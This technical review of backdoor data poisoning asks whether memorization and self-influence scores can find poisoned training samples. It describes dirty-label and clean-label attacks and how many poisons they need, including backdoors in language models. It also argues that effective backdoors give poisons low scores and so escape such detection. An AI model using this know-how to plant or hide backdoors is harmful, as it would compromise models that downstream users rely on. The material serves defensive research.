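# Memorization and self-influence scores of poisoned training samples

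## Background: scoring a training example's effect, and what a backdoor is

Memorization scores and self-influence scores measure how much a machine-learning model's behaviour on a single training example depends on that example having been in the training data. A score near zero means that the model would have behaved much the same on the example without training on it, while a high score means that the rest of the training data would not have produced the same behaviour. Researchers have used these scores to find labelling errors and to study why neural networks fit unusual examples, and have also tried them on data that an attacker has planted.

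A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a word or some subtler feature. The attacker usually installs the backdoor by inserting or altering training examples, which are called poisons. Poisons seem likely to score high, and if they do, a defender could find them by sorting the training set by score. Their scores should be high if the model stores each poison as a separate exception, but low if it learns one rule, that the trigger implies the attacker's output.

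### A patch on a stop sign

The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) with the first backdoor poisoning attack, described in *BadNets*. One of their targets was a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the detector on the clean and altered images together.

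The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unpoisoned data, so a user who tested it only on clean images would not have noticed the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified that sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

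These are dirty-label poisons: the label is wrong for the content. The usual measure of how well such an attack works is the attack success rate, which Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define as a share of test inputs:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{number of test inputs with } y\neq t \text{ and } f(T(x))=t}{\text{number of test inputs with } y\neq t}.$$

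Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its true label, $f$ is the trained model, $T$ is the operation that adds the trigger, and $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The condition $y\neq t$ excludes inputs from the target class, which the model would label $t$ even without a backdoor. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, using a black-and-white pattern in the corner as the trigger. About 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, were enough to create a very effective backdoor.

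Wrong labels also make the attack easier to detect. In another test, the same researchers trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss (the penalty for a poor prediction) on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisons. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 poisons, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average. A person looking through those images would see mislabelled poisons, such as a frog or a truck labelled "bird".

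Clean-label poisons avoid this because their labels match their content. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats dirty-label and clean-label attacks as the two main families. The obvious clean-label attack adds the corner pattern to pictures that already belong to the target class, but it mostly fails. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model can classify these pictures from their ordinary content, so training does little to make it rely on the pattern.

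They therefore made the birds harder to recognize. Before adding the pattern, they changed each image's pixels slightly in the direction that most raised the loss of an independently trained model, while keeping the picture plausible to a human. With 75 such images, the attack success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label attacks, but they assume a more realistic attacker who can contribute data but cannot choose the labels.

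### The memorization score

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to train with it, train without it, and compare. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace this leave-one-out idea back to work on regression by Cook and Weisberg in 1982. In their notation, the leave-one-out effect of training example $z_i$ on some input $z_{\text{te}}$ is

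$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{LOO}}(z_i, z_{\text{te}}) = \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}};\theta_{\setminus i}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{te}};\theta),$$

where $\theta$ are the parameters after training on everything, $\theta_{\setminus i}$ are the parameters after training on everything except $z_i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. A positive value means that the example helped.

The memorization score applies the same idea to the training example itself, and counts correct answers instead of loss. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it as the difference between two probabilities:

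$$\text{mem}(i) = p_{\text{with}}(i) - p_{\text{without}}(i).$$

The first term is the probability that a model gets example $i$ right after training on the whole training set. The second is the same probability after training on everything except example $i$. Both probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the initial weights. Suppose models get an image right in 95% of training runs that include it and in 15% of runs that leave it out. Its memorization score is $0.95-0.15=0.80$. For a typical image, the two figures might be 99% and 98%, which gives a score of 0.01. Models fit both images well when they train on them, but the typical image scores lower because models can nearly always get it right from the rest of the data.

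High scores are common in ordinary data. About 32% of the examples in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, had estimated scores of 0.3 or more. Among the high-scoring images they examined, Feldman and Zhang found atypical pictures, ambiguous ones and labelling errors. A defender who sorts by this score will therefore find many rare but legitimate examples among the high scores, even if every poisoned example ranks high.

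Computing the score as written is impractical for large datasets. Estimating it to within a standard deviation of $\sigma$ requires training on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ models without each example, or about $n/\sigma^2$ models for $n$ examples. With 50,000 examples and $\sigma=0.1$, that is five million training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead train each model on a random 70% of the data, so each example is in the training set of roughly 70% of the models. They estimate its score as the difference in accuracy on that example between the models trained with it and those trained without it. Because they use the same models for every example, the number of runs depends on the desired precision but not on $n$. They trained 4,000 models for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, giving about 2,800 models with each image and 1,200 without it. For ImageNet they trained 2,000.

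To save compute, they also tried training one full network and then retraining only its last layer on the random subsets. On CIFAR-100, they found 18,099 examples with scores above 0.25 with the full method and 38 with the last-layer method, because most of the memorization had already happened in the deeper layers.

If an attacker has planted 75 poisons, a model whose random subset lacks one of them will still have trained on about 52 of the other 74. The subset estimate therefore measures what one poison adds when most of the others are present. In this respect it is close to a leave-one-out effect, and it does not directly measure the poisons' combined effect.

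### Estimates from gradients

Training most large models thousands of times is impractical, so many researchers estimate an example's effect from a single run. They build these estimates from the gradient of the loss on the example, a vector describing how the loss would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from robust statistics for this purpose. Imagine giving a training point $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective. The best parameters $\hat\theta$ then shift, at a rate of $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ per unit of extra weight, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The chain rule turns the shift in parameters into a change in the loss at a test point:

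$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This is the influence function. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so $-\frac{1}{n}\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})$ estimates the leave-one-out effect without any retraining.

When the test point is the training point itself, the expression becomes $-\nabla_\theta L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z)$. This cannot be positive, because giving an example more weight does not raise its own loss. Most later work flips the sign so that a large positive number means a large effect. The resulting score is the squared length of the gradient, rescaled by $H^{-1}$. Koh and Liang interpret the rescaling as a measure of how strongly the other training points resist the removal of $z$. The score is higher when $z$ pulls the parameters in a direction that has little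 effect on the loss for the rest of the data, and it tends to be lower when the training set contains similar examples.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition. Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a small convolutional network of 2,616 parameters that had not converged, and the predicted and actual changes in loss still had a correlation of 0.86, though accurate estimates are harder to get for larger networks.

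TracIn, a method from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, needs no Hessian and no minimum. In its ideal form one watches training step by step. Whenever the optimizer takes a step on example $z$, one records how much the loss on another example $z'$ falls, and at the end one adds up the falls. For small steps each fall is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Replaying a whole training run is impractical, so the working version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints. With $g_c(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at checkpoint $c$, and $\eta_c$ for the learning rate there, the score is

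$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c\; g_c(z)\cdot g_c(z').$$

With $z'=z$ the dot product of two gradients becomes the squared length of one:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z) = \sum_{c=1}^{k}\eta_c\,\lVert g_c(z)\rVert^2.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that there are three checkpoints and the learning rate is 0.1. An example that the model fits slowly might have gradient lengths of 4, 2 and 0.5, for a self-influence of $0.1\times(16+4+0.25)\approx 2.0$. An example that it fits quickly might have lengths of 1, 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of about 0.1. In both cases, most of the score comes from the earliest checkpoint. An example with a small gradient throughout gets a low score, however important it is to the finished model.

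### Self-influence and cross-influence

Each of these formulas takes a training example and an input whose prediction that example may affect. In self-influence, the two are the same example. In cross-influence, the input is different from the training example, and for backdoors it is typically a test input that carries the trigger. Feldman and Zhang describe the memorization score as the self-influence case of a general formula, and Hammoudeh and Lowd define memorization as an example's influence on itself.

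A defender can compute self-influence with only the training set and the model, whereas cross-influence also requires a suspicious input to start from. Such an input is available in what NIST calls poison forensics, where someone has already caught an attack on a deployed model and wants to trace it back to the training data. Papers on detecting poisons often use cross-influence, and their successes are little evidence that self-influence would also work.

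Koh and Liang used both self-influence and cross-influence. To find spam emails with flipped labels, they ranked the training set by self-influence, since mislabelled examples tend to score high. They used cross-influence to study a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will return to hospital. They deleted 20 children from the training data, leaving only four, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of those misclassified children, they computed the influence of every training patient on the prediction. Each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient on the list. This resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted a trigger, because a few training examples that share a feature spoil predictions for other inputs with that feature.

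Self-influence and cross-influence can rank the same examples in opposite orders. For example, a poisoned training example and a triggered test input might both have gradients of length 1 that point in nearly the same direction (cosine 0.9). An unusual but clean training photograph might have a gradient of length 3 that is nearly orthogonal to the test gradient (cosine 0.05). Under TracIn at a single checkpoint, ignoring the learning rate, the photograph has the higher self-influence (9 versus 1), but the poisoned example has the higher cross-influence on the test input (0.9 versus 0.15).

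### Learned exceptions or a learned rule

On the learned-exception account, a model fits poisons the way it fits labelling errors. Feldman and Zhang argue that if the rest of the dataset does not predict an example's label, a training algorithm can only fit the example by memorizing the label. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" seems to be such a case. On the learned-rule account, the rest of the dataset does predict the label, because it contains the other poisons, which all have the trigger and the target label. A model trained on 74 of them should therefore predict the target label for the 75th.

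Suppose, again with invented numbers, that models trained on all 75 poisons give a particular poison its target label in 99% of runs. If that poison is an exception, removing it might cut the figure to 5%, for a memorization score of 0.94. If the poisons teach a rule, removing it leaves the figure at 99%, and the score is zero. Removing all 75 would bring the figure close to zero in either case. So exceptions should have high individual scores, while examples of a shared rule should have low individual scores but a large effect as a group. Garima and colleagues note more generally that deleting one of several near copies from a training set is likely to have no effect, even when the copies are influential together.

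Hammoudeh and Lowd report the same pattern for related training examples at large. Let $E$ stand for the size of an effect on some fixed input, and let the set $D$ consist of the examples $z_1,\dots,z_m$. The group effect, meaning the joint effect of the whole set, often exceeds the sum of the individual effects:

$$E(D) > E(z_1) + E(z_2) + \dots + E(z_m).$$

Adding up individual scores can therefore badly understate the effect of a set of poisons. Gradient estimates don't easily fix this, because the influence function is a first-order approximation around the trained model. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that this approximation can be inaccurate for groups, since removing many examples can change the parameters a lot.

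One early reason to lean towards the rule is a high attack success rate, since the test inputs are new to the model and memorizing each poison separately would not obviously affect them. Memorized examples can affect new inputs, though, which weakens this evidence. Feldman and Zhang found many memorized training images that raised accuracy on particular test images. But those test images were typically near duplicates or close look-alikes of the training images, and most of them gained from only a single training image. A backdoor that works on nine stop signs out of ten affects a much wider range of inputs.

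The internal activity and training losses of backdoored models also suggest that they rely on the trigger. In the traffic-sign detector, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons still responded to the trigger after the detector's upper layers were retrained on Swedish signs. Multiplying the neurons' input weights by 20 in the retrained detector lowered accuracy on triggered signs from 61.6% to 45.1%, and lowered accuracy on clean signs by less. Tsipras and colleagues tracked the loss on their clean-label poisons during training. With the trigger in place, the loss was as low as on clean images, or lower. When the trigger was removed from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the model was not relying on the images' other content.

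Neither experiment retrained the model with individual poisoned samples removed. A model could learn a general rule about the trigger and still memorize a few atypical poisoned samples.

Defences tend to assume either the exception account or the rule account. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that defenders typically treat poisons as outliers in the training set, which fits the exception account. They prove that, without assumptions about the structure of the data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature. In line with the rule account, they build their own detector on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data.

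However, a low score does not show that the model learned a shared rule. A clean-label poison can also score low because the model can predict its label from its content, even without the other poisons. TracIn scores are harder to interpret because they add up gradients over training and do not estimate the effect of removing an example. If the poisons share a rule, a poison's gradient may be large until the model learns the trigger and small afterward, so its self-influence depends on how quickly the model learns the trigger.

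With a single dirty-label poison, nothing else in the training set connects the trigger to the target, and both accounts predict a high score. Their predictions differ only as the attacker adds more poisons.

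## Theory: how much one poison matters among many

### From attack success to memorization score

Suppose an attacker picks $k$ images at random from outside the target class, adds the trigger to each, and gives each the target label. Now take one of these poisons out and train on everything else. The model has never seen that image, which has the trigger and belongs to another class, so it is just like the test inputs that the attack success rate counts. The model gets the left-out poison "right" only if it gives the attacker's output. Averaged over the poisons, then, $p_{\text{without}}$ is the attack success rate of models trained on the other $k-1$ poisons. Call that rate $A_{k-1}$, and let $F_k$ be the share of poisons that a model fits when it trains on all $k$. Then

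$$\text{average memorization score} = F_k - A_{k-1},$$

and if the model fits all its training data, $F_k=1$ and the average is $1-A_{k-1}$.

At 99% attack success the average score is therefore about 0.01, and at 50% it is about 0.5. With a single poison, $A_0$ is the rate at which a clean model gives triggered inputs the target label. This rate is usually close to zero, so the score is close to 1.

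This is a special case of a result in Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), which first defined the score. Memorization scores, averaged over random training sets, equal the gap between test error and training error, apart from a negligible difference due to the one missing example. For poisons, the relevant test error is the attack's failure rate. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly argues that, for any example, the score in effect measures how well a model generalizes to it from the rest of the training set.

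This is awkward for a defender, because dirty-label poisons should stand out most when the backdoor doesn't work. Once the backdoor works 99% of the time, their average score is about the same as a typical clean photograph's, and far below 0.3, which about a third of ImageNet images reach.

The score also differs from a poison's effect on new triggered inputs, which on average is $A_k-A_{k-1}$. If a few poisons are too weak to install a backdoor, the model may memorize every one of them (scores near 1) while new triggered inputs are unaffected. With a reliable backdoor, both quantities are near zero. In between, where attack success climbs steeply, one more poison can have a large effect on new inputs. The gains from adding poisons one at a time add up to $A_k-A_0$, the group effect.

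### What the relation assumes

The derivation holds only if the poisons resemble the inputs used to measure attack success. It fails if the attacker chooses hard images. It also fails if the attacker copies training images and leaves the originals in place, because the model then trains on the same content with its true label. In that case, the left-out poison is probably harder to predict than a fresh triggered image, and its score is probably higher than the formula suggests.

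The trigger must also be equally strong in training and testing. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, analysed regularized linear classifiers on data drawn from two Gaussian clouds. They varied the trigger strength $\alpha$ in training but kept it fixed at test time. For squared loss, the weight that the classifier puts on the trigger direction is approximately

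$$\frac{a\alpha}{b+c\alpha^2},$$

with positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. This rises and then falls, so attack success peaks at a finite training strength. The researchers saw the same peak in a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. But the response to the poisons' own, stronger trigger is $\alpha$ times that weight, or $a\alpha^2/(b+c\alpha^2)$, which only rises. Past the peak, a left-out poison becomes easier to predict while the measured attack gets weaker. The average score can then be much lower than one minus the reported success rate.

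The argument also assumes that the model fits its poisons. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) found settings in which strongly regularized classifiers stayed accurate on clean data but did not learn the backdoor. Poisons that a model fails to fit have low scores because both probabilities in the score are low. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) provides an extreme case. It solves for the classifier that minimizes the average loss over an entire poisoned distribution, as if training data were unlimited. No single example can change that classifier, so every memorization score is zero, even if the attack succeeds only 60% of the time. In general, $1-A_{k-1}$ is an upper limit on the average score, and a model reaches it only if it fits every poison.

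In Feldman and Zhang's subset estimate, a model that lacks one poison also lacks about 30% of the others, so the estimate reflects attack success with fewer poisons. Suppose that 100 poisons give 99% success but 70 give only 60%. If 99 poisons work about as well as 100, the true average score is about 0.01, but the subset estimate is about 0.4. A backdoor that is barely strong enough could therefore look memorized only because of how the score is estimated.

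### Single poisons and the average

An average of 0.01 could mean that every poison scores 0.01, or that one in a hundred scores 1 and the rest score 0. But it limits how many can score high. If no score is negative, at most 4% of the poisons, or three out of 75, can score 0.25 or more. Feldman notes that negative scores are possible but not expected for most practical algorithms. At 50% success, the average hardly constrains individual scores.

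Scores should vary somewhat from poison to poison, because a trigger may be hard to see against a busy background, or the image may be such a clear example of its true class that its content outweighs the trigger. Poisons do differ in training. *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that models never forgot roughly 62% of them once learned, but forgot the others at least once.

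Poisons also seem to differ in how well they teach the backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a language model. Some random draws of 22 poisons produced an effective backdoor and others did not. This evidence is rough, with three runs at each poison count. It also concerns the poisons' effect on other inputs, and a poison that teaches the trigger well is not necessarily hard for the model to predict.

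### Clean-label poisons

For clean-label poisons, the content alone keeps the score low. If models correctly classify 94% of target-class pictures they have not trained on, the average score is at most 0.06. This limit holds however often the backdoor works, so attack success no longer determines the score.

Tsipras and colleagues' altered images fall between the two kinds, because the alterations make the content harder to recognize. If models recognize 40% of the altered birds from content alone, these poisons could have an average score of up to 0.6 before the model has learned the trigger. Once the model can predict the label from the trigger alone, the average drops towards zero, as it does for dirty-label poisons.

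A clean-label poison can be essential to an attack and still have a low memorization score. In *Checkerboard* (2026), a single clean-label image was enough to make the attack succeed on most triggered CIFAR-10 test images. There would be no backdoor without that image, but its memorization score is close to zero if the model would have classified it correctly without training on it.

### A worked example with one feature

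Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, makes the arithmetic visible. The following is an illustration and not a model of a real network. Let the only feature be the trigger, equal to 1 when present. There are $k$ poisons, each with a target output of 1, and no clean example has the feature. The model chooses the weight $w$ that minimizes

$$k(1-w)^2+\lambda w^2,$$

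where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w_k=\frac{k}{k+\lambda}.$$

Since the output on a triggered input is just $w_k$, this is also the group effect: removing all $k$ poisons would take the output from $w_k$ to 0. Removing one poison changes it by

$$w_k-w_{k-1}=\frac{\lambda}{(k+\lambda)(k-1+\lambda)}.$$

Each poison's squared error is $(1-w_k)^2=\lambda^2/(k+\lambda)^2$, and the squared length of its gradient is four times that. With $\lambda=1$:

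| Poisons | Output on a triggered input | Change from removing one | Squared error of each | Squared gradient of each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |

As the number of poisons $k$ grows, the group's effect rises towards 1 while each member's effect falls roughly as $1/k^2$. With 100 poisons, the individual effects add up to 0.0099, about a hundredth of the group effect of 0.990. Khaddaj and colleagues found that in neural networks too, the margin on triggered inputs rises with the number of poisons.

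Gradient-based self-influence shrinks for a related reason. The better the model learns the trigger from the poisons, the smaller the error left on each one. At the end of training, each poison's squared gradient is about 1/2,500 as large with 100 poisons as with one. The influence function also divides by the Hessian, which here grows with $k$, so its estimate falls even faster, as $2\lambda^2/(k+\lambda)^3$. With 100 poisons, the estimate closely matches the true rise in a poison's own loss when it is removed from training (both are about 0.000002). With a single poison, the estimate is 0.25 but the true rise is 0.75.

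TracIn adds up squared gradients over training, so its score declines more slowly as poisons are added. If $w$ starts at zero, every poison begins with a squared gradient of 4 regardless of how many others there are. More poisons push $w$ up faster and shorten the period of large gradients. With a negligible penalty and small steps, the accumulated score falls as $1/k$.

The influence estimate also depends on which model the gradients come from. Cinà and colleagues multiply the poisons' loss by a factor $\beta$ and raise it from 0, for a clean classifier, to 1, for a poisoned one. The slope of the loss on triggered inputs at $\beta=0$ is a sum of influence-function values over pairs of poisons and triggered test inputs. In the ridge example, the output becomes $\beta k/(\beta k+\lambda)$. For 100 poisons and $\lambda=1$, its slope is 100 at $\beta=0$ and about 0.01 at $\beta=1$. Both slopes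 are first-order estimates of the same group effect, whose true size is 0.99. A defender who has only the poisoned model gets the second estimate, which makes the poisons look almost irrelevant.

The fall can also be abrupt. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyses a model in which one example is enough to cover a whole group. It proves that every member of a group of two or more then has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero, since the others still cover the group. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) gives a small example of this with several clusters of points, where only the point that is alone in its cluster has a non-zero value.

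One alternative is the Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over all possible orders of adding the training data. In the coverage model, it gives each of $m$ members $1/m$ of the group's value. These shares sum to the group effect, but each of 75 poisons would still get only about 0.013 of it.

### Memorization capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) ask what makes a learning problem vulnerable to backdoors. Their answer is a different quantity with a similar name. They consider two-class problems in which some classifier $h^*$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ labels the clean data perfectly. The attacker makes dirty-label poisons from random examples of the non-target class by adding a trigger that does not change their true label. The learner then picks a classifier from $\mathcal{H}$ that makes the fewest training errors.

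The memorization capacity is the largest number $r$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1,\dots,X_r$ that a classifier could label at will without disturbing the clean task. More precisely, for every choice of labels $b_1,\dots,b_r\in\{-1,+1\}$ there must be some $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ with

$$h(x)=b_i \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x)=h^*(x)]=1,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. To analyse a given attack, Manoj and Blum restrict the sets to those that the attacker can produce by adding an allowed trigger to non-target inputs.

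Linear classifiers are the simplest case. Suppose each input is a list of $d$ numbers, but all clean inputs lie in a subspace of only $s$ dimensions. For a flat sheet in a three-dimensional room, $d=3$ and $s=2$. If a trigger moves an input off the sheet, the classifier can put any weight on the direction perpendicular to the sheet without changing its outputs for inputs on the sheet. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is at least $d-s$, which is 1 for the sheet. By contrast, the capacity is zero for linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin and whose clean data fill a solid convex region around the origin, because any change in the boundary's direction would misclassify some clean inputs.

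A capacity of zero for the attacker's sets rules out a successful attack under their definition, and a capacity of one or more makes an attack possible. In the second case, for a failure rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on new triggered inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to plant on the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

poisons, where $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. A fixed number of poisons keeps working as their share of the training set shrinks towards nothing.

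Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that the number of poisons in the theorem may be a very large constant when the permitted failure rate is small. A linear classifier has VC dimension $d+1$, so on CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values each, a 10% failure rate gives about 30,000 poisons, ignoring constant factors. Tsipras and colleagues succeeded with 75 on a neural network. The theorem gives a sufficient number of poisons, and an attacker may need far fewer.

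### Number or share?

Other theories give the poisons' share a larger role. Much of the disagreement comes down to whether clean data vary along the trigger direction. In the ridge example, suppose that $c$ clean examples also contain the trigger feature but have target 0. The weight becomes

$$\frac{k}{k+c+\lambda},$$

so adding such clean examples dilutes the poison. If clean examples never contain the feature, $c=0$ and only the number of poisons counts, as in Manoj and Blum's linear case.

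Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, derive a similar formula for random data that vary equally in every direction. With a negligible penalty, the average response to the trigger is proportional to $\alpha^2\theta/(1+\alpha^2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the share of poisons. Since $\theta=k/n$ for $n$ training examples, this equals $k/(k+n/\alpha^2)$, so clean data act like a penalty of $n/\alpha^2$, which grows with the dataset. With 50,000 examples and a trigger ten times as large as the clean data's standard deviation ($\alpha=10$), this penalty is 500, and 75 poisons reach 13% of the maximum response. With 500,000 examples, reaching 13% takes 750 poisons.

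Seddik and Seddik also find this dependence on the share of poisons in linear models, but they find a weaker one in a model that can learn a feature for the trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 100, keeping attack success constant requires a trigger ten times as strong in a linear model, but only about three times as strong in their feature-learning model.

Peinemann and colleagues prove that one poison can suffice in linear models and some neural networks. Their guarantee for linear classifiers requires the poison's size to grow with the amount of training data, though much smaller poisons were enough in their experiments. They also review bounds that become looser as the share of poisoned samples falls, but a loose bound is not evidence that an attack fails. For text, *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) states its theorem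 in terms of the share of samples that contain the trigger.

Experiments on language models mostly suggest that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) installed a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Across the 161 fine-tuning runs in *SilentCall* (2026), no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisons, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

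*Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports an exception, in which the poisons changed how often a model mentioned a chosen subject. Using 2,000 poisons with 3,000 clean examples worked as well as using 4,000 with 6,000. The ridge example suggests this may be because clean data competes more directly with a broad shift in behaviour than with a rare trigger.

### Does capacity imply high scores?

Manoj and Blum's theorem implies that poisons can have low memorization scores on average even when the model has the capacity to memorize them. Suppose the training set contains one more poison than the theorem requires. If one poison is left out, enough remain for the theorem to apply, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model fails to give the attacker's label on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new triggered inputs. The left-out poison is such an input, so the average score is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$,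 or 0.02 when both are 1%.

The two uses of "memorization" differ in what they count. Capacity counts sets of inputs, where all inputs in a set $X_i$ receive one label and the set counts once whether it holds one input or infinitely many. Manoj and Blum distinguish their notion from the memorization of rare examples that Feldman studied. Their capacity measures a model's room for extra behaviour on inputs outside the clean distribution, which the model can use to learn a rule about the trigger.

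Poisons can use the same spare capacity that a model uses to fit exceptions. For example, an attacker could plant 75 poisons in the training data of a linear classifier with 75 spare dimensions. If the poisons shared one trigger, they would take up one dimension, and each would get a low score. If each poison had its own trigger in a separate dimension, no poison would help the model predict another's label, and all 75 would get high scores.

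## Leave-one-out evidence from isolated corrupted samples

An isolated dirty-label poison and an ordinary labelling error should both have memorization scores close to 1. Researchers have scored labelling errors in several ways, but they have studied examples that carry a trigger much less.

### Mislabelled images

Feldman and Zhang identified labelling errors by eye among their high-scoring images and didn't deliberately mislabel any images themselves, so we can't tell from their results what share of labelling errors score high.

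Garima and colleagues planted errors so they could count how many their method found. They first trained a network on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. They then relabelled 5,000 of the training images (10%), giving each the wrong class that this network rated most likely, and trained a network on the altered data. It fitted 99.6% of the training labels, so it must have learned nearly all the wrong ones, and its test accuracy was 87.0% instead of 93.4%.

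The top fifth of images ranked by TracIn self-influence contained more than 80% of the planted errors. Rankings by influence functions and representer points each had fewer than half of the errors in the top fifth. More than 4,000 of TracIn's 10,000 top-ranked images were mislabelled, compared with about 1,000 in a random 10,000.

TracIn adds up gradients instead of leaving examples out, so this is only indirect evidence about memorization scores. It does suggest that corrupted examples don't get low scores just because there are many of them. There were 5,000 errors here, far more than the 75 poisons in the CIFAR-10 backdoors described earlier. Many of the errors probably resembled one another too, since the most likely wrong class for a cat is often "dog". But most cats in the training set kept their correct label, and a cat labelled "dog" had no feature, such as a backdoor trigger, that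 reliably set it apart from them.

### Shuffled captions

*Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025) compared CLIP models trained with and without corrupted examples. CLIP models learn from images paired with captions, using one part to turn images into vectors and another to do the same for text. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

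CLIP does not output a class label that could be right or wrong, so the researchers replaced accuracy with a measure of alignment. For a model $f$, an image $I$ and its caption $T$, and leaving aside random alterations of the training data, it is

$$A(f,I,T)=s_f(I,T)-\operatorname*{avg}_{t}\,s_f(I,t)-\operatorname*{avg}_{i}\,s_f(i,T),$$

where $s_f$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and $t$ and $i$ run over captions and images from unrelated test pairs. Alignment is high when an image is close to its own caption and both are far from everything else. The memorization score, CLIPMem, is the alignment in a model $f$ that trained on the pair minus the alignment in a model $g$ that did not:

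$$\text{CLIPMem}(I,T)=A(f,I,T)-A(g,I,T).$$

The researchers divide each score by the difference between the highest and lowest scores in the dataset, which puts the results on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no memorization.

Training a separate $g$ for every pair would take too much computation. Instead, $f$ and $g$ shared most of their training data, which came from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The shared data was supplemented with 5,000 candidate pairs for $f$ alone and a different set for $g$ alone. To test the effect of wrong captions, the researchers shuffled the captions among 500 of the candidates.

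| Candidate pairs | Average CLIPMem |
|---|---:|
| All candidates, when every caption was intact | 0.438 |
| The 4,500 intact pairs, when 500 others had shuffled captions | 0.440 |
| The 500 pairs with shuffled captions | 0.586 |

The pairs with shuffled captions scored about a third higher than the intact ones, and their presence hardly changed the intact pairs' average. But the two groups' scores could still overlap a lot. When no captions were shuffled, the top-scoring 20% of samples already averaged 0.552. Some of those samples had bad original captions, including a photograph among the ten highest scorers captioned "I am unable to see an image above". Others were unusual, so sorting by CLIPMem would probably mix the shuffled pairs with many legitimate ones.

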